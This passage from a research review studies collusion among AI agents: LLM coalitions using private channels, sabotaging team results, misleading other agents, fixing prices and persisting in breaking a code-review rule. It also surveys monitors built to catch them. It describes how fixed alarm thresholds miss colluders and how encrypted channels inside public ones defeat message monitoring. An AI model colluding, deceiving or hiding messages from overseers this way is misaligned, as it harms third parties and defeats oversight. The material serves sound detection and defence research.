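Their main measure of actions, the coalition advantage, is the outsiders' average regret minus the members' average regret. An agent's regret here is the amount it could have added to its own share of the score by switching alone, which is the gain that NashConv adds up. A positive coalition advantage means that the members made better use of their options than the outsiders did.

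This measure can miss a third party's loss. Suppose two tickets are worth 10 and 4 to an outsider, and the coalition agrees to take the first, so the outsider takes the second. If claiming a taken ticket brings a large enough penalty, the outsider could not have done better alone, so its regret is 0 even though the coalition reduced its score by 6. Coalition advantage can also rise when the members choose better without making anyone else worse off. To measure exploitation, a tester would compare the outsiders' scores with and without the coalition.

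### Collusion on paper

Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents in each team a private channel, without hinting that they should collude. They compared each model's results with its results on the same problems without the channel, across 19 models and ten versions of the task.

Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. If rises and falls were equally likely, 11 or more rises would occur about a third of the time. The average rise was 0.31, with a 95 percent interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so there is no clear evidence that the channel changed what the agents did.

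The channel had a clearer effect on how they talked. A separate model rated the conversations for signs of collusion from 0 to 5, and the average rating rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). This is still weak evidence of willingness to collude, because on one of the three scales used, 1 means very weak hints of collusion and 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that a private channel gives the pair more room to communicate, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of secrecy.

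When the pair was told to maximise its own joint reward, coalition advantage rose in 15 of 19 models. A result like this would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time.

Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then often choose ordinary actions. Agents based on Kimi-K2 did this in the ticket task. Letting them choose first made little difference, although better choices were available to them. Telling the colluding pair to deceive and manipulate the others raised its advantage less than telling it to maximise its joint reward.

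One model, GPT-4.1-mini, seemed to use a private channel to gain an advantage without being told to. Nakamura and colleagues ran it on 50 versions of the task and found an average rise in advantage of 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But they picked this model because its first ten results looked high, and they included those ten in the larger sample, so the estimate is probably too high. They call the result exploratory.

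The hospital task gives stronger evidence of harm. Some coalitions were instructed to damage the team's result even if they did worse themselves. When such a coalition included the agent that controlled shared supplies, the team's normalised regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30, compared with roughly 0.04 to 0.09 in ordinary teams. Coalitions of hospital departments raised it to between 0.13 and 0.20 with GPT models, but only to 0.07 with Kimi-K2. The harm therefore depended on the members' roles as well as the coalition's size.

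These figures measure a loss to whoever relies on the team. They don't show how much of that loss came from coordination, because the saboteurs usually received a private channel along with their hostile instructions. The natural comparison would be two saboteurs who could not talk to each other.

### Whether persuasion helped the coalition

Nakamura and colleagues also told coalitions in the ticket task to influence the other agents by presenting poor choices as helpful, claiming authority, or offering favours. They conclude that persuasion generally lowered the coalition's regret and that misleading help worked most consistently.

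Their detailed results are less clear. They tested each tactic with three models on three communication networks, which gives 27 comparisons with a coalition that didn't use persuasion. The persuading coalition's average regret was lower in 13 of them and higher in 14. Misleading help and claims of authority each lowered it in five of nine cases, and favours did so in three. Some attempts backfired because the colluders all went for the same task.

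Some of these differences are probably noise, since each condition had only five runs. They are also differences in the coalition's regret, so even if that regret clearly fell, a tester couldn't tell from it what the persuaded agents lost.

### Price agreements without a benchmark

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight sellers, who all had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also describes as collusion.

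The agreements are clear evidence that the sellers were willing to collude. The matching prices are harder to interpret, because sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price when they compete hard, each undercutting the others until the price is close to cost. Collusion would keep the price higher, but Anthropic gives no figure for the buyers' loss.

Testers need the right baseline to judge how collusion affects prices. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes a small pilot in a two-seller market with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.93. In three of five markets, the sellers settled on prices near the monopoly level. Replacing one of them with a fresh agent ended the collusion but didn't restore competition, because fresh sellers opened above the monopoly price. If a tester had used these uncoordinated sellers as the baseline, collusion would have appeared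 to lower prices.

The baseline may also be partly coordinated already if its agents are copies of one model, like the players in Liar's Poker. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their software project the same name.

### What survives when the reward or the partner goes

Cahyono's main experiment examines what happens after two agents have started breaking a rule together. It uses a game designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two agents check each other's code. The rule allows an agent to accept its partner's work only on the basis of a complete log, but the log is always too long to send. Agents earn points for judging the work correctly, so accepting it anyway usually earns points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

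For each of three models, Cahyono saved the full histories of 15 pairs at their second collusive episode, then continued each history several times, making a different change each time. The table shows the percentage of later episodes that were collusive.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
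| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Both replaced, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude, so the reward started the behaviour, but most pairs kept colluding after it stopped. Replacing one agent after the reward had stopped ended joint collusion only because the newcomer always followed the rule. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73, 99 and 56 percent of its decisions.

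When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to break the rule too. Two collusive episodes occurred within five episodes of the swap in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 and 4 of 15. Fresh DeepSeek pairs always started colluding that quickly, so an experienced partner could make no difference. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

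The agents seem to keep colluding because of what is in their memory. Wiping it ended collusion in every case, but removing only the old messages, the private notes or the reasons for past decisions usually didn't. The exception was GPT-6-Luna, which stopped colluding when its old messages were removed.

None of these results measure a third party's loss, and the agents may not have caused any, since their partners' work was often correct. When Cahyono made it possible to send complete logs and planted faulty work, colluding agents accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, they never lied to an auditor to protect a partner. The experiment shows that the agents shared a habit of breaking one rule, but it doesn't show that they planned to exploit anyone.

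The result still matters for measuring exploitation, because a tester might run a coalition first, then remove its reward and use the same agents as the uncoordinated control. If the agents keep colluding, the target loses almost as much in the control as in the test, and the effect of collusion appears close to zero. The tester therefore needs to run the control first or use agents with no memory of the coalition run.

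### When several agents make the same claim

A coalition can also mislead an agent by making a false claim look like common knowledge. Suppose a buyer's agent starts out undecided about a product, and each independent reviewer is right 70 percent of the time. Three favourable reviews multiply the odds that the product is good by (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7, which makes the agent 93 percent sure. If one person wrote all three, the agent should be at most 70 percent sure, because they provide no more evidence than a single review, and they may provide none if that person is the seller.

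Nakamura and colleagues varied the number of hostile agents in the meeting task. These agents all repeated the same false claim about one participant, for instance that this person would be away all week. Belief in the claim usually rose roughly in proportion to their number across most of the communication networks tested. The number of hostile agents had less effect on the team's overall score.

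When each hostile agent instead spread a false claim about a different participant, the others believed the claims less but the team's score fell more. Belief often stayed low in networks where agents could easily check a claim with others. The number of agents who believe a claim is therefore a poor measure of the damage it does.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the number of sources or the number of messages made the claim persuasive, because adding hostile agents also increased the number of times it was repeated. A test with a single hostile agent that posts the claim just as many times would separate the two effects. All the agents were based on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now dated model, so the effect may be weaker in current models.

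Adding colluders can make a coalition less effective at some tasks. Cahyono cites a 2026 study of price collusion by Keppo, Li and colleagues, who found that adding sellers reduced collusion between language models, though not steadily. Agreeing on a price gets harder as a group grows, but colluders who only need to repeat a claim don't have this problem.

Two of Anthropic's experiments show why an agent cannot simply trust or distrust a majority. In the first, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As that scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 percent. As one benchmark, Anthropic used a rule that drops a scout once two others contradict it. The rule works against one liar, but if two liars agree and only one honest scout covers the same facts, it drops the honest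 scout.

In the second experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The results show how often agents let an apparent consensus override decisive evidence. However, no agent lied, so the experiment did not test an attack, and the group size did not vary.

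Agents that shop in online marketplaces face the same difficulty with coordinated reviews and fake identities. One operator can supply the whole majority, much as one bidder can pose as two in a VCG auction. None of these experiments measured how much a buyer loses as a result. A direct test would post the same false claim in the same total number of messages from one, three or ten accounts, and record what the buyer's agent pays. In the control, the same accounts would write their reviews independently.

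### Detecting colluding language models

Conversations are an unreliable sign of collusion because agents may discuss it without doing it, or do it without discussing it. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe one setting where the text revealed the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. They instead examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces text. A small classifier called a probe gives each agent a suspicion score, and a second step combines the scores for the group.

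The second step is difficult because the monitor doesn't know who might be colluding. Even five agents can form 26 groups. For each group *G*, the monitor can calculate a likelihood ratio:

Λ(*G*) = probability of the scores if *G* colludes / probability of the scores if nobody does.

It can then use the largest ratio or an average over all groups. Rose and colleagues argue that neither is likely to be best in every case, because the better choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows. In their experiments, no method was best across all models and tasks.

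A monitor that checks after every round also has more chances to raise a false alarm. If the rounds are independent, the monitor can multiply the ratios from successive rounds and raise an alarm only when the product reaches 1/α. The chance of ever flagging an honest group is then at most α, if the model of honest behaviour is correct.

For a 1 percent limit, the threshold is 100. If the monitor suspects one particular pair, and each round's outcome is twice as likely under collusion as without it, the monitor needs seven rounds, since 2⁷ = 128. If it averages over all 26 groups and the evidence favours only one of them, that group's product has to reach about 2,600, which takes 12 rounds, five more than when the monitor already suspects the right pair.

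Rose and colleagues trained their probes on committee discussions and tested them on a blackjack game in which colluders used hidden signals. For each of the four models, the best method had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen colluding run higher than a randomly chosen honest run at least 99 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few examples from the probes' training data, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

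A monitor in real use may do worse, because its operator must choose a method and an alarm threshold in advance. Rose and colleagues cite a later study in which the probes still ranked runs well when colluders knew about the monitoring, but a fixed threshold could miss many more of the colluding runs. The probes also carried over only partly to settings where collusion arose without instructions. The operator also needs access to every agent's activations, which a marketplace or auction site won't have for its customers' agents.

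## Protecting an agent against coalitions

A better strategy can remove only the avoidable part of an agent's loss, such as the 1 per round that A saves in the odd-one-out game by switching from "always heads" to a fair coin. An operator can reduce the rest only by changing the game or making it harder for colluders to join the same game.

### The strategy with the highest guarantee

Suppose A picks heads with probability *h*. If B and C both pick heads, A averages −2(1 − *h*), and if both pick tails, it averages −2*h*. If they differ, A sides with one of them and earns 1. The most A can guarantee is the largest *g* that satisfies

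*g* ≤ −2(1 − *h*), *g* ≤ −2*h* and *g* ≤ 1.

The first two conditions add up to 2*g* ≤ −2, which gives A's safe value of −1, reached only at *h* = ½.

The linear program for the team's best attack contains the same answer. It chooses probabilities *p* for the joint plans to maximise the team's guaranteed payoff *v*, with one condition for each of A's actions:

- If A picks heads, *v* ≤ 2*p*(tails-tails) − *p*(heads-tails) − *p*(tails-heads).
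- If A picks tails, *v* ≤ 2*p*(heads-heads) − *p*(heads-tails) − *p*(tails-heads).

The average of these two limits is *p*(heads-heads) + *p*(tails-tails) − *p*(heads-tails) − *p*(tails-heads), which cannot exceed 1, so the team cannot guarantee more than 1. The weights of one half in this average are also A's strategy, because the average is the team's payoff when A picks heads half the time. Solvers find these weights, known as the dual solution, along with the main answer, so computing the team's best attack this way also gives the agent's best defence.

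The same holds in games with several moves, where Farina and colleagues build the team's program from conditions on the lone player's decisions. In column generation, the weights form the lone player's strategy *y**, and the final *y** guarantees that player the most. Regret-based learning also produces strategies for both sides. Zhang and colleagues note that the average strategies fall short of the optimum by at most the two sides' total regret divided by the number of rounds.

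These programs assume that the coalition gains whatever the agent loses. In other games, a designer who wants a guarantee can set the attackers' payoff to the negative of the agent's payoff. If there is a bystander, the designer also has to fix its strategy or treat it as an attacker.

### What the guarantee costs against honest opponents

A strategy built for the worst case does not exploit the mistakes of ordinary opponents. Suppose B and C don't collude, but each picks heads 90 percent of the time out of habit. The table compares A's two strategies.

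| A's strategy | Against two independent players | Against a colluding pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads | +0.16 | −2 |
| Fair coin | −0.64 | −1 |

Tossing a fair coin raises A's payoff by 1 per round against colluders and lowers it by 0.80 against independent players. A should therefore toss the coin only if the probability of collusion is above 0.80/1.80, or about 44 percent. An agent in the Lemonade Stand game faces a similar choice, since a seller who picks spots at random is safe but misses out on alliances.

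### Games in which the colluders are hidden

An agent often does not know which players are working together. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang et al., 2023) studies this problem in games such as Mafia and Avalon, where players are secretly assigned at random to two teams. Members of the smaller team know which team everyone is on, while most members of the larger team know only their own role.

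To define an equilibrium, Carminati and colleagues split each player into two versions. One plays when the player is randomly assigned to the honest team, and the other plays when the player is a traitor. Everyone else sees the same name on both versions' moves and messages. Each version has a fixed team, so the usual team definitions apply. A hidden-role equilibrium is a team-maxmin equilibrium for the honest versions, meaning the joint strategy that earns them the most when the traitors know it and respond as harmfully as they can. In the stricter form, a single adversary controls all the traitors.

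Honest players cannot choose a secret joint plan beforehand, because they don't yet know who their teammates are. They also have to commit to a strategy before the traitors do. Otherwise, the honest players could agree on a long password that the traitors' strategy did not anticipate, and anyone who failed to say it would be exposed.

Finding such an equilibrium is NP-hard in general. But for a fixed number of players, it takes time polynomial in the size of the game if players can send private messages, a single adversary controls the traitors, and the traitors are always a minority. The method first adds a trusted mediator. Honest players tell the mediator what they see and follow its advice, while traitors may lie to it. This leaves a two-player zero-sum game between the mediator and the adversary. The honest majority can then replace the mediator with a cryptographic protocol.

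### What the Avalon solutions show

In Avalon, players vote on who goes on a series of missions, and any spy on a mission can secretly sabotage it. The loyal team wins if three missions succeed. In most versions, one loyal player, Merlin, knows who the spies are, but the spies still win if they correctly guess who Merlin is at the end. A spy called Mordred is invisible to Merlin. Carminati and colleagues computed the loyal team's exact chance of winning in versions with two spies:

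| Version | 5 players | 6 players |
|---|---|---|
| No Merlin | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Merlin sees both spies | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Merlin sees one spy | 0.410 | 0.525 |
| Merlin sees neither spy | 0.278 | 0.291 |

The result when Merlin sees both spies follows from the protocol, which lets Merlin reveal the spies without revealing itself, so they can only guess which of the three or four loyal players is Merlin. With five players, a Merlin who sees only one spy provides 30 percent of the improvement that a fully informed Merlin does, and with six players 46 percent. A defender who has identified only one member of a coalition may therefore still be in considerable danger.

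In one respect, an agent is easier to defend against a coalition in Avalon than in poker, because Avalon's loyal players win or lose together and so have a reason to pool what they know. Honest poker players compete with each other, so an agent among them usually has to form its own beliefs.

### How DeepRole forms beliefs

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built DeepRole, a program that plays five-player Avalon. The roles can fall in 60 ways. DeepRole starts with equal belief in each and updates by Bayes' rule:

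new belief in an assignment ∝ old belief × probability of each player's moves under that assignment.

DeepRole then sets the probability of every impossible role assignment to zero. If a two-player mission fails, for example, at least one of the two must be a spy, which rules out 18 of the 60 assignments. The program needs this step because it calculates each player's probabilities separately. Without it, the program could still treat both players as loyal, because the calculation for each one could attribute the failure to the other.

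DeepRole combines these beliefs with regret-based learning and 45 neural networks that estimate the value of positions. As with Pluribus, the learning method may not reach an equilibrium, so Serrino and colleagues tested DeepRole in actual games. Playing with four humans, DeepRole won 60.0 percent of its games, while a human in its place won 48.1 percent. DeepRole played only 80 such games, and its advantage is about twice the standard error. On the loyal team, where it had to find the spies, it won 51.4 percent against 40.3 percent for humans, but it played only 37 games in that role, so the difference could be due to chance.

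The evidence is stronger for games among copies of DeepRole. When the other four players were copies of the program, a fifth copy on the loyal team won 34.4 percent of games, while a human in the same role won 25.6 percent. Both rates are far below the exact value of 66.7 percent, which assumes private messages. DeepRole neither sent nor read messages, so part of the gap may come from the loyal team's lack of communication.

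A poker agent can update its beliefs in the same way, but it can rarely rule anything out. Almost any raise could come from an honest player, so its beliefs will usually change slowly.

### Always defending, never defending or defending on suspicion

Let *q* be the probability that two opponents at a table are colluding. Let *s* be what a defensive strategy saves when they are, and *c* what it costs when they aren't. Always defending is better than ignoring collusion if

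*q* · *s* > (1 − *q*) · *c*, or *q* > *c*/(*c* + *s*).

An agent can also wait for an alarm before defending. If the alarm goes off at a fraction *d* of colluding tables and a fraction *f* of honest ones, this policy gains *q* · *d* · *s* − (1 − *q*) · *f* · *c* compared with ignoring collusion.

The poker experiment by Mazrooei and colleagues suggests values for *c* and *s*. Constant defence cost a strong player about 12 mbb/game. Their paper gives a colluding pair's advantage as 53 mbb/game, but the seat-by-seat results in Mazrooei's thesis average to about 59, so *s* is at most about 59 against that pair. The table shows the gain over ignoring collusion, in mbb/game, using *c* = 12 and *s* = 59 and assuming an alarm that catches 80 percent of colluding tables and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest ones.

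| Probability of collusion | Always defend | Defend after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −11.3 | −0.7 |
| 5% | −8.5 | +1.2 |
| 20% | +2.2 | +8.5 |
| 60% | +30.6 | +27.8 |

The agent can make the same decision at each table. With these figures, it should defend whenever it puts the probability of collusion above 12/71, or about 17 percent. An alarm raises an initial estimate of 5 percent to 30 percent, so the agent should defend, but it raises an initial estimate of 1 percent to only 7 percent, so the agent should play normally.

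The true saving is probably smaller than 59 mbb/game, because part of the loss may be unavoidable. The player that defended only against real colluders had a small lead, which implies a saving of about 14 mbb/game at the colluders' tables, with an even larger standard error. If *s* is 14, defending after an alarm loses money at a 5 percent rate of collusion. An operator should therefore measure the saving directly by playing both strategies against newly trained colluders.

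The probability of collusion also depends on the agent's policy. Colluders will look for agents that never defend themselves and may avoid those that do, so an operator who switches off a defence because collusion has become rare may cause collusion to return.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, study teams in which one member may have been taken over. They argue that agents become too cautious if they treat every teammate as a possible enemy, so they train agents to update their beliefs about which teammates have been taken over and act on those beliefs. They prove that in the long run these agents do at least as well against the worst adversary as agents that never update, because their beliefs approach the truth. This result is less useful in a short match, where a colluder can play honestly until one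 valuable hand and give the agent no evidence to update on before then.

### Training against a mixture of opponents

An agent can learn when to defend if it trains against both colluding and independent opponents:

1. For each game, draw the number of colluders at random, including zero.
2. Fill their seats from a pool of trained coalitions and the other seats with independent players, without telling the agent which is which.
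3. Train the agent on these games, with enough memory to notice how the others behave.
4. Freeze the agent, train a new coalition against it, add that coalition to the pool and repeat.

The share of games with colluders acts as the probability *q* in the calculation above. An agent that met colluders in half its training games will probably defend too often if they appear at one table in twenty.

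In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) trained groups of six agents to share a resource. At each step, every agent either claims the same single unit or yields. A lone claimer gets the whole unit, while several claimers waste a fraction of it and split the rest. If nobody claims, the unit goes to whoever has the least. A group that always yields wastes nothing, but a single defector who always claims takes everything, six times its fair share.

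The training games had zero, one or two defectors. With no defector present, the trained groups used at least 97 percent of the resource, so the defence wasted very little. A newly trained defector took only 1.2 to 1.5 times its fair share, depending on how much of the resource competing claims wasted. Groups that had trained only against a fixed defector that always claimed let a newly trained one take about twice its fair share.

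However, a defector that claimed at every step took 1.3 times its share when conflict wasted 30 percent of the unit, and 3.9 times its share when conflict wasted 90 percent. Savcı concludes that the training deters attackers that respond to punishment but does not make the group immune. Testers should therefore include scripted attackers that ignore punishment as well as trained ones.

### Coalitions larger than those in training

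Savcı also trained groups with up to four defectors and tested them against coalitions of one to three that had learned together. A lone defector took up to 1.6 times its fair share, and three took at most 1.07 times theirs. These ratios are not directly comparable, because three defectors out of six cannot take more than twice their share. The test coalitions were also smaller than the largest in training and did not include the stubborn attackers that did the most damage elsewhere.

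A further test put agents trained in groups of six into larger groups. Eight defectors among 48 agents took 1.5 times their share even when conflict wasted 90 percent. Eight is more than the two defectors in training, but a smaller proportion of the group. A lone defector among 24 agents took 8.8 times its share, because one agent is hard to notice in a large group and the others responded too late.

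In StarCraft, training teams against attacks on one member at a time only partly protected them against coordinated attacks. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that teams trained this way won 87.5 percent of games under single-member attacks but 59.1 percent under coordinated ones. Teams trained against coordinated attacks won 93.4 percent of games under those attacks and 99.4 percent of games without an attack.

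On a map with eight soldiers, the standard attack disrupted one soldier and then three that came to help. Teams that had trained against this attack withstood it better than teams that had trained against attacks on fewer helpers. Training against attacks on four helpers also worked less well, because the disruption was so severe that the team learned poorly. Developers therefore cannot rely on training against the largest coalition they can imagine.

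Defences for language-model agents mostly try to identify the attackers. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five with two attackers that endorsed each other's false answers. This misled the groups in 46 to 54 percent of tasks on average, depending on the model, compared with 32 to 47 percent when attackers spread misinformation individually. The two attacks used different tactics, so coordination may not explain the whole difference.

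GroupGuard records which agents support or question each other, gives suspicious agents trick questions that tempt them to reveal harmful aims, and blocks messages from those it catches. It detected attackers with up to 88 percent accuracy in groups where two of the five agents were colluding.

Other work suggests that coordination adds less. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) reports that the success rate was 5.34 percent lower in relative terms when attackers cooperated than when they acted independently. Its defence corrects misleading sentences in the agents' messages. *BlindGuard* (2025) learns what normal behaviour looks like, so it needs no examples of attacks, and it remained effective in systems of 20 and 50 agents. A larger system does not necessarily contain a larger coalition, so a developer who expects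 five colluders should test with five.

### Identity checks and random seating

Changes to the setting can reduce even the loss that A cannot avoid on its own, mainly by keeping colluders apart. If a colluding pair takes 1 per round from A, and A meets such a pair at one table in a hundred, A's average loss is 0.01 per round.

Random seating can protect an agent from a colluding ring if the ring is small. Suppose an agent plays at a six-seat table with five opponents drawn at random from 999 accounts. If ten of those accounts belong to one ring, at least two of them will sit with the agent at about 0.09 percent of tables. If the ring's operator controls 100 of the 999 accounts, the figure rises to about 8 percent. Ten times as many accounts make such tables about 90 times as common, so random seating works only if opening accounts is difficult.

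Identity checks are meant to make it difficult for one operator to pose as many participants, but there is little direct evidence that they work against AI agents. Results from prisoner's dilemma competitions are discouraging. Colluding teams won despite limits on entries, and one team entered programs under a false name. A determined operator could also pay real people to lend their accounts.

A secret credential can be more useful than a name. Carminati and colleagues describe a vote among two honest players and a traitor, in which the honest side wins if the players elect one of its members. The traitor can pretend to be honest, so the honest side wins at most two thirds of the time. If the two honest players hold secret cards with different marks and everyone announces a mark, the traitor can copy only one, so at least one honest player makes a unique claim. The honest players elect that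 player and always win. This method depends on the honest players holding different cards, and it would fail if the traitor could steal or buy one.

### Limits on repeated pairing

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends shuffling agents between groups, regularly adding new ones and mixing models from different developers. It argues that collusion needs stable conditions and that copies of one model are more likely to settle on the same behaviour. These are proposals, and the evidence from Cahyono's experiments is mixed, since newcomers often learned to break the rule too while doing so still benefited them.

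Limits on how often two accounts may meet should work best against collusion between separately owned agents, which need time to find each other and to punish betrayal. These limits do little against a single operator whose accounts already share a plan and can use it with any partner.

Separating players can also make collusion harder to detect. The poker method of Mazrooei and colleagues scores pairs of players over more than a million shared hands, and a site that keeps separating players will never collect that much data on a pair. Such a site would need to look for signs of collusion across whole groups of accounts.

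### Limits on private messages

A coalition can still carry out a plan made in advance when private messages are banned, so a ban removes only what the messages would add to that plan. In the odd-one-out game, B and C take 1 per round from A without communicating during play. An operator who runs several accounts can also share information between them outside the platform, where a ban has no effect.

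A ban on private messages can help the attackers when most players are honest and share a goal. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, one of five players is secretly a traitor. All five choose a 0 or a 1 at the same time, and the honest players win only if all five choices match. The honest players win 1/16 of the time with no messages or with public ones, which the traitor can read. They win 1/6 of the time with private messages, because they can coordinate with less risk that the traitor learns their choice.

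Banning private channels may not keep messages readable for the operator's monitors. Carminati and colleagues point out that players can use public-key cryptography to create a private channel inside a public one, by publishing keys that others use to encrypt messages only the key's publisher can read. To stop this, a platform would have to restrict what agents can write in public, for instance to a fixed list of bids or offers. Colluders could still signal through their choice of bid, but each signal would carry less information and might cost them money.
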